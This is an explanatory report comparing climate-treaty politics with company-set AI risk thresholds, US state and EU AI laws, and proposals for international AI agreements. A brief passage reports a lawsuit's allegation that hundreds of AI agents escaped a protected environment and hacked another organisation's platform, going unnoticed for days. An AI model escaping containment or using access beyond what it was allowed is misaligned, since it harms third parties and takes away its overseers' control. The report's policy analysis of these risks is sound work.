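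The philosopher Martino Traxler would give up trying to settle historical debts. According to *Collective Action and Climate Change*, he argues that an agreement should not overburden rich countries, because it would do the world too much harm if they stayed out. A poor country could reply that this rewards the rich for threatening to do so.

Governments tend to favour the principle that costs them least, so it is hard to tell whether they believe in it or are just bargaining. China and India joined the ozone treaty after rich countries agreed to pay into a fund, which suggests that time and money can settle a dispute over principle. But replacing coal in those two countries would cost far more.

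### The cases compared

| Case | Free riding | Domestic conflict | Veto rules | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US never ratifies Kyoto | Fits: China and India had no limits | Fits: industry, unions and coal states objected | Fits: 34 senators could block it | Fits: the two sides disagreed about exempting poor countries |
| Canada leaves Kyoto | Partly: the US had no limit | Fits: a new government opposed the target | Does not fit: Parliament had backed the target | Partly: the minister complained about China |
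| EU caps emissions | Awkward: it acted without the US | Partly: free allowances reduced opposition | Fits: no single country had a veto | Partly: poorer members get extra allowances |
| EU exempts long-haul flights | Partly: others resisted paying | Partly: Airbus feared losing orders | Does not fit: the law had already passed | Partly: governments disputed the EU's right to charge |
| Shipping price stalls | Does not fit: ports could charge every ship | Partly: oil producers led the opposition | Does not fit: a majority chose delay | Partly: island states wanted a stricter levy |
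| Paris relies on pledges | Fits: many members, modest cuts | Fits: US pledges change with the president | Fits: Obama could join without the Senate | Fits: each state judges its own fair share |
| US Congress rejects a cap | Partly: senators wanted a charge on imports | Fits: coal-state Democrats objected | Fits: most bills need 60 votes | Little bearing |
| Ozone treaty succeeds | Fits: trade limits hurt outsiders | Fits: DuPont could sell substitutes | Awkward: it had to pass the same Senate | Fits: poor countries got time and money |

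The best-known case, the American refusal to ratify Kyoto, fits all four explanations, so it cannot show which matters most. Cases that fit only some of the explanations are more informative.

Europe's carbon market is hard to explain by free riding, because the EU went ahead with it after the United States had rejected Kyoto. Member states did free ride within the market by issuing too many allowances, and the EU stopped this only by taking the decision away from them. The case is also hard to reconcile with Aklin and Mildenberger's argument, because European governments did respond to what another country had done. Bush's rejection of Kyoto helped persuade Germany, the opposite of the effect that free riding would suggest.

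Canada's withdrawal from Kyoto shows that a treaty can fail without anything like the US Senate. Domestic politics explains the timing better than free riding does, although Canada's environment minister blamed the absence of the United States and China. Canada ratified Kyoto in December 2002, 21 months after Bush had rejected it, and China had never had a target. The main change before the withdrawal was the election of a Conservative government in 2006. However, American competition had made the target unpopular from the start, and the Liberals had done little to meet it.

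The shipping talks are the hardest case for all four explanations. Free riding would have been difficult and no country had a veto, yet a majority voted for delay after the American threats. Domestic interests may explain why the United States and the oil producers opposed a carbon price, but not why other governments gave in. Explaining that also requires considering a large country's power to punish smaller ones, which the table leaves out.

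The ozone treaty also weakens the case for blaming the Senate's two-thirds rule. The Senate approved that treaty in 1988 with no votes against it, under the same rule that applied in 1997. A high threshold blocks a treaty only when many senators have a reason to object.

### Nordhaus's climate club

If free riding is the problem, an obvious remedy is to make it expensive. The economist William Nordhaus proposed a "climate club" whose members would all charge an agreed minimum price for carbon, for example $25 a tonne. They would also put the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members, however cleanly the exporter made them.

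He gives an example in which all other rich countries have joined a club with a $25 carbon price, and the United States is deciding whether to follow. All amounts are per year:

1. Without a tariff, joining would raise US spending on emission cuts from $0.3 billion to $11.9 billion. The benefit from less climate damage would rise only from $7.3 billion to $10.7 billion, so the United States would lose $8.2 billion by joining.
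2. With a 4 per cent tariff, staying out would also cost it $15.6 billion in trade.
3. As a member, it would gain $36.7 billion from its own tariffs on the countries still outside, mainly because a large importer can push down the prices that foreign sellers receive.
4. Joining would therefore leave it $44.1 billion better off than staying out.

The gain from tariffs would disappear if every country joined, but by then a country that left would face tariffs from all the others.

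Nordhaus tested 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff in a model of the world with 15 regions. With no tariff, no region joined. At a carbon price of $25 a tonne, a 3 per cent tariff was enough to secure all the potential gains from cooperation, and at $50 a 5 per cent tariff secured nearly all of them. At $100, cutting emissions was so costly that most regions preferred to pay the tariff unless it was very high, and even a 10 per cent tariff did not bring in every region.

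This limitation is serious because a price of $50 a tonne in every country would cut emissions by 36 per cent in the model, well short of net zero. Nordhaus chose his prices to match estimates of the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide, and the US estimate of $190 is nearly twice the highest price he tested.

Nordhaus also assumes that nobody retaliates. That was optimistic even in 2015, because foreign governments had threatened European companies over the airline charge three years earlier. *Dynamic climate clubs* (Nordhaus, 2021) extends the analysis from one period to several, but governments would still have to believe that the tariffs would last.

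Nordhaus acknowledges that the tariffs would conflict with existing trade law, and he wants governments to amend it to permit the penalties and forbid retaliation. But the World Trade Organization normally decides by consensus, so the countries facing the tariff could block the change. The club would also move much of climate policy into trade law, which raises the question in the title of Legal Planet's *Should the WTO Run International Climate Policy?* (2015).

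Fairness would also be a problem. Nordhaus would excuse the poorest countries, but middle-income countries would have to meet the same carbon price as rich ones. South Africa, whose economy depends heavily on coal, joined in only 45 per cent of the combinations that included a tariff, the lowest rate of any region.

The EU's carbon charge on imports resembles the club but is much weaker. It applies to the emissions from making certain goods, while most of a country's emissions come from things it does not export. Nordhaus notes that the United States exports less than 1 per cent of the electricity it generates, so a charge of this kind would barely affect its coal plants. He finds that such charges do little to bring countries into an agreement. The ozone treaty's trade rules were closer to his idea because they applied to countries for being outside the treaty. But they restricted only one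 small group of products, while the club's tariff would apply to everything a non-member exports to members.

### Whether national policy took the treaty's place

The claim that national climate policy was not enough to produce a treaty is easily confused with the claim that it took the treaty's place. The second claim implies that governments would have been more willing to accept binding limits if they had passed fewer laws of their own.

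National policy was almost certainly not enough. The EU has capped industrial emissions for more than twenty years, and carbon prices now cover about 30 per cent of global emissions, yet the major emitters are no closer to a common limit than they were in 1997.

The timing does not fit the claim that national policy replaced a treaty. Developing countries ruled out new commitments in 1995, and the US Senate set its conditions in 1997. Hardly any country had a national limit on carbon dioxide then, so national limits cannot have caused either decision. The EU is also a poor example of replacement. It later built the world's strictest large carbon market, but it still asked for a binding treaty in Copenhagen and accepted a second Kyoto target.

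National rules on other gases have sometimes delayed treaties and sometimes helped them. The first national rules on CFCs delayed a treaty, but the threat of stricter American rules later helped bring one about. The US law on HFCs also made the Kigali Amendment easier to ratify.

Experiments offer some indirect evidence that one country's commitments can encourage others. *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, by Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger, reports three experiments in ten major emitting countries. A foreign government's unconditional promise to act raised public support for ambitious policy, but a promise to act if others did the same did not. This favours leading by example over bargaining, but the experiments measured support for climate policy in general, and people who want stricter policy at home may not want a binding treaty.

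Harstad's theory gives a reason for caution, because a country that invests early in clean energy may weaken its own bargaining position. Suppose that two countries must agree how to divide a cut of 100 tonnes, that each tonne costs either of them €60, and that they always share the total cost equally:

- If neither invests in advance, each cuts 50 tonnes and pays €3,000.
- If one invests and lowers its cost to €20 a tonne, it has to cut 75 tonnes and the other only 25. Each now pays €1,500.
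- The investment saves €3,000 in all, but half of this goes to the country that did nothing. If the investment costs €2,000, it is worthwhile for the two together but not for the country that pays for it.

A government that expects such talks may therefore do less at home beforehand. In Harstad's model, a series of short agreements can leave countries worse off than no agreement, because each new round of talks discourages investment. Long agreements reduce the problem. In this theory, the prospect of a treaty can hold back national policy, but the theory does not show that national policy makes governments less willing to sign a treaty. A country with cheap clean energy would find a given limit easier to accept.

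Direct evidence on that question is scarce. Harstad relies on theory because Kyoto and Paris provide only two observations of a global climate agreement. Researchers could compare governments' negotiating positions before and after national climate laws passed. They would still have to separate the effect of the laws from the convictions behind them, because governments that want strict limits at home are more likely to want them abroad.

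## Company-set AI risk thresholds compared with national climate pledges

AI developers choose their own risk thresholds, much as governments choose their own climate targets under the Paris Agreement. A risk threshold is a level of capability or risk at which a developer says it will add safeguards or stop. A typical threshold is the point at which a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. No treaty sets such thresholds, but since 2024 many leading developers have promised to define their own, and California, New York and the European Union have turned parts of that promise into law.

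Most writers who compare AI with climate policy are thinking of a future agreement between states. The parallel between companies' risk thresholds and countries' climate pledges is largely an inference from the wording of the rules.

### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies, among them OpenAI, Google and China's Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The policy database AGORA reproduces the text. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies promised to:

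- set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable"
- set out in advance what they would do if a model reached a threshold
- "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguards could keep the risk below the threshold.

The commitments are voluntary. A company may change its approach as the science develops, as long as it publishes its reasons. It should consult its home government on its thresholds, but only "as appropriate".

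Each company also promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve published frameworks as of December 2025, only ten of them from the original sixteen signatories. Many governments were similarly late with their climate pledges for 2035.

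Nine of the twelve frameworks contain capability thresholds, and eight set conditions for halting development. The thresholds are hard to compare even when they concern the same danger. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI asks whether a model would give novices meaningful help beyond what tools available in 2021 could give. Google DeepMind compares the expected harm with the harm expected in a world without generative AI. Anthropic asks whether a model could "significantly help" people with basic technical training, and Microsoft sorts models into four levels of risk. Climate pledges are also hard to compare, since some countries promise cuts from a past year's emissions and others from forecast emissions.

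In Seoul, twenty-seven countries and the EU agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe AI risks, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. China attended but did not sign. The Paris AI summit produced no shared thresholds, so each company still sets its own.

### Laws in California, New York and the EU

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, is the first state law to require standardised safety disclosures from developers of the most advanced models, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), each must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously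 publish" a safety framework that describes how the company defines and assesses its thresholds.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, for example through a cyberattack that a model carries out without human supervision. But it sets no maximum level of danger, and each company chooses the thresholds at which it will act.

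The main advance on the Seoul commitments is the requirement that companies "comply with" their own frameworks. A company that breaks its framework, or makes a materially false statement about following it, faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can bring the case. But a company can lawfully weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so a developer about to cross its own threshold could raise the threshold first.

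New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025 and an amended one, closer to California's SB 53, on 27 March 2026. The central duty of large developers, as the law firm Davis Polk summarises it, is to "implement, publish, and adhere to" safety frameworks. The amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. Private citizens cannot sue under the Act. The state's Department of Financial Services will have broad rule-making powers, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), so New York may be able to tighten some requirements without passing another law.

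The EU's rules carry much larger penalties. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". These duties are binding, but providers can demonstrate compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. Under Measure 4.1 of the code, which METR quotes, signatories "will" define risk tiers that "are measurable" and include at least one that the model has not reached.

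The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion in Europe, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

### The threat of federal pre-emption

SB 53 includes a provision that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", as DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. But an executive order cannot repeal state laws, so opponents need Congress or the courts to block them.

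Members of Congress put forward several texts in 2026:

- A House draft in June would have pre-empted state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).
- The FRONTIER Act, which House members introduced in July, would set uniform national standards for independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).
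- A Senate draft in September would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, while overriding state laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

As of early December 2026, there was no sign that Congress had passed any of these proposals. SB 53 remained in force, and the RAISE Act was due to take effect in a few weeks. The Senate draft would go furthest beyond company-set thresholds, because it would let the government stop a model that its developer considered safe.

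### How OpenAI and Anthropic changed their commitments

OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework* (2023) allowed it to release a model only if the remaining risk was "medium" or lower in each of four areas, including persuasion. The second version, from April 2025, no longer tracks persuasion. It also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

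This clause resembles a climate pledge that depends on what other countries do. It protects OpenAI from losing business to a less careful competitor, but it also means that one developer's carelessness can lead another to loosen its own limits.

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it dropped a promise to stop training more capable models if its safeguards were inadequate from the third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The company argued that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Canada's government had used similar reasoning when it withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol, which placed no limits on the United States or China.

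All twelve frameworks in METR's survey provide for updates, and revisions can also make a framework stricter. AI changes quickly, so a fixed threshold could soon be out of date. But the company that a strict threshold would restrict also decides whether new evidence justifies a looser one.

### The comparison with Paris

| | Paris Agreement | Seoul commitments | SB 53 | EU code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
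| Who sets the limit? | Each country | Each company | Each company | Each company, with measurable risk tiers |
| Can it be weakened? | Disputed; each new pledge "will" go beyond the last | Yes, with public reasons | Yes, with a published justification | Yes, but the EU's AI Office oversees the framework |
| Who reports? | Governments, every two years | The company | The company, to the public and the state | The company, to the AI Office |
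| Who checks? | Independent experts and other governments | Nobody in particular | The attorney general | The AI Office |
| What does a breach cost? | Reputation | Reputation | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to 3 per cent of turnover |

In all four cases, the country or company that must respect the limit also chooses it. The EU's carbon market had the same weakness in its early years. Governments planned to issue too many allowances to their own industries, until the Commission cut the amounts. The AI Office could do something similar by insisting on stricter thresholds. California can't do this under SB 53, which lets the state punish a company for breaking its framework but not because the framework is weak.

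Paris has a stronger system of outside review than the Seoul commitments. A company that signed them only has to explain how, "if at all", outsiders are involved in assessing its models. SB 53 requires companies to describe how they use outside evaluators, but not to hire any. It does protect employees who warn the authorities about a serious danger, which gives the state a source of information that climate treaties lack.

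Self-reporting also fails if a company does not know what its models are doing. Four advocacy groups suing five AI companies make this point in Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). They allege that in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped a protected environment and hacked into another organisation's platform. They say OpenAI did not discover this until days later.

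### Companies and the courts

A prosecutor can take a company to court without its consent, whereas the International Court of Justice can usually hear a case against a state only if that state has accepted its jurisdiction. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, accusing it of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). Advocacy groups had filed their own case a few days earlier. They could not seek penalties under SB 53, which only the attorney general can enforce, and relied instead on California's general law against unfair competition.

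Canada withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol by giving a year's notice, but a company cannot withdraw from a law that way. The AI risk thresholds that companies set for themselves could therefore become more enforceable than national climate pledges, although a maximum penalty of $1 million is small for a company with billions in revenue.

Courts can also make common limits harder to reach. A September 2026 lawsuit accused four developers of coordinating to slow AI development, potentially at the expense of paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. Governments can negotiate a common limit without the risk of breaking that law, which is a reason to expect a binding one would have to come from them.

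### Measuring danger

Climate negotiators can measure emissions in tonnes, but dangerous AI capability has no agreed unit, so many laws and treaty proposals use computing power as a substitute. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) explains that models trained with more computing power tend to be more capable, and that outsiders can detect and count computing hardware. But the treaty proposals it reviews set the first threshold at levels from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range. Governments would also have to revise the threshold regularly, because better algorithms let developers build an equally capable model with less computing power.

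Tests of the models themselves are even less reliable. Scholefield and colleagues report that researchers consider such testing an immature science, partly because small changes in a question's wording can greatly alter a model's score. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, adds that nobody has yet defined capability levels that would withstand attempts to get around them. The contrast with tonnes of carbon is an inference from these two papers.

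The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) proposes tradable permits for computing power, with random audits and escalating penalties. Computing power would provide a common unit, but it wouldn't measure danger. Carbon trading works because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it is emitted, whereas two models trained with the same computing power may differ greatly in what they can do and how well their developers control them. A permit market would therefore limit the scale of training more reliably than the risk.

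### Few developers and single failures

An AI agreement should be easier to negotiate and monitor than a climate treaty, because only a few companies can train the most advanced models, while nearly 200 governments take part in the climate talks. In Barrett's model of self-enforcing treaties, an agreement can keep only a few members when the gains from cooperation are large. That limit would matter less if a few members accounted for most of the danger. But more developers may reach the same level as algorithms improve and training becomes cheaper.

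The harm from AI may also depend much more on the least careful participant than the harm from emissions does. If nine of ten countries with equal emissions stop emitting and the tenth carries on as before, total emissions fall by 90 per cent. But suppose that ten AI developers each have a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, or about 1 per cent between them. If nine eliminate the risk but the tenth rushes and raises its own to 5 per cent, a catastrophe becomes about five times as likely.

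These probabilities are invented. Small risks from several developers do add up much as emissions do, but no large economy could multiply its emissions by fifty in a year, while nobody knows how much more dangerous one model could be than another. A government that misses a climate target can also make deeper cuts later, whereas a developer could not undo a pandemic that its model had helped to start. Broad participation, the main strength of the Paris Agreement, would therefore reduce AI risk less if even one leading developer stayed outside.

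### The dispute over a Paris-style AI agreement

Ana Palacio, a former Spanish foreign minister, wants governments to adopt the Paris model for AI. In *AI needs its own Paris Agreement* (Pearls and Irritations, 2026), she praises the climate agreement's voluntary commitments, regular updates and broad participation. Her version would add common thresholds for closer scrutiny, mandatory incident reports and independent testing of dangerous systems. It would also have political bodies that could impose consequences on those who ignored their commitments.

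Palacio takes these stricter elements from nuclear arms control. The Paris Agreement has no equivalent of the common thresholds or penalties, which is partly why so many countries joined it. An AI agreement that included them would have to attract members in some other way.

Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* is more cautious, noting that governments may avoid criticising others' climate policies for fear of drawing attention to their own failures. A stricter treaty could fail as Kyoto did if the countries that contribute most to AI risk refused to sign. According to the article, most experts who compare the two fields prefer a scientific body like the UN's climate panel to a treaty. It argues that a broad agreement would still be valuable as a sign that rival powers can cooperate.

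Others see the climate record mainly as a warning. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* attributes the weakness of AI rules to the shift of power to private companies, governments' fear of driving innovation abroad, and the failure of global institutions to solve collective problems. Its main example of that failure is climate change. The fear of losing innovation resembles the worry about carbon leakage, but it may be stronger in governments that also see AI as a source of military power.

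The blogger act65 (2025) is more pessimistic in *Why AGI is not like climate change*, arguing that most problems of this kind become easier to solve as the damage becomes visible and cooperation starts to look worthwhile. Artificial general intelligence (AI with broad human-level ability) would not, because the first to build it could win an enormous prize before the harm was clear.

The climate record supports only part of this argument. Governments tightened the ozone treaty as evidence of damage accumulated, but worsening climate damage has not led them to adopt enforceable limits on carbon dioxide. AI can cause visible harm before it reaches human level, and the lawsuits of November 2026 followed incidents with existing models. It is too early to know whether such incidents will make governments more willing to accept common limits.

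China's role is another point of disagreement. *Notes from the other existential risk* says many climate campaigners once regarded China as a wrecker because it refused binding targets and contributed to the collapse of the Copenhagen talks. China now makes more than 80 per cent of the world's solar panels. The essay compares the campaigners' view with a similar argument about China's role in AI. The example is a good reason not to rule out Chinese cooperation, but it is weaker evidence that China would accept a binding limit, since at COP31 China still defended each country's right to design its own pledge.

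### Treaty limits and rules for leaving

Some researchers would replace company-set thresholds with a limit set by treaty. Scholefield and colleagues propose that developers who exceed a set amount of computing power should have to undergo audits of their models, security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes could pause development if it judged the risk unacceptable, a decision that the Seoul commitments leave to companies. But the institutes would have to rely partly on the same immature tests as the developers.

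Finke imagines a treaty in which NATO members and China set a ceiling on the computing power that anyone may use to train a model. During the first five years, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the ceiling. If the members could not agree on them, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. A country could leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice.

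The notice period is short so that members can withdraw quickly if a country outside the treaty starts building a data centre that could let it overtake them. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of such a facility took roughly that long. Being able to withdraw should also make governments more willing to join, since they may change their minds about AI's risks and benefits more quickly than about other matters.

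The Canadian and American withdrawals from climate treaties show the harm in making a treaty easy to leave. Finke partly accepts this objection to a withdrawal clause, and would omit the clause if no country outside the treaty had a realistic chance of developing advanced AI.

Another way to deal with outsiders is to restrict trade with them, as the ozone treaty did, which made staying out costly. By analogy, members of an AI treaty might be able to restrict sales of advanced chips to non-members, since only a few companies make those chips. Finke assumes that members could not switch off one another's AI development and would comply mainly to protect their reputations, as they do under Paris.

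### The declarations of November 2026

On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The declaration sets no deadlines and no common risk limits.

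The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call. Google and Meta had signed the Seoul commitments, and the United States had joined the governments' promise to develop shared thresholds. Negotiators gave up binding targets in the Paris Agreement, and nearly every country joined. The Paris Call is at least as loose, but only six countries have signed it.

Two weeks later, on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). He wants independent oversight to back it, which would be a stronger check than the Paris Call's optional testing. But he cannot oblige any government to take part, and a year is short compared with the four years governments needed to negotiate the Paris Agreement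 after they agreed in Durban to begin.
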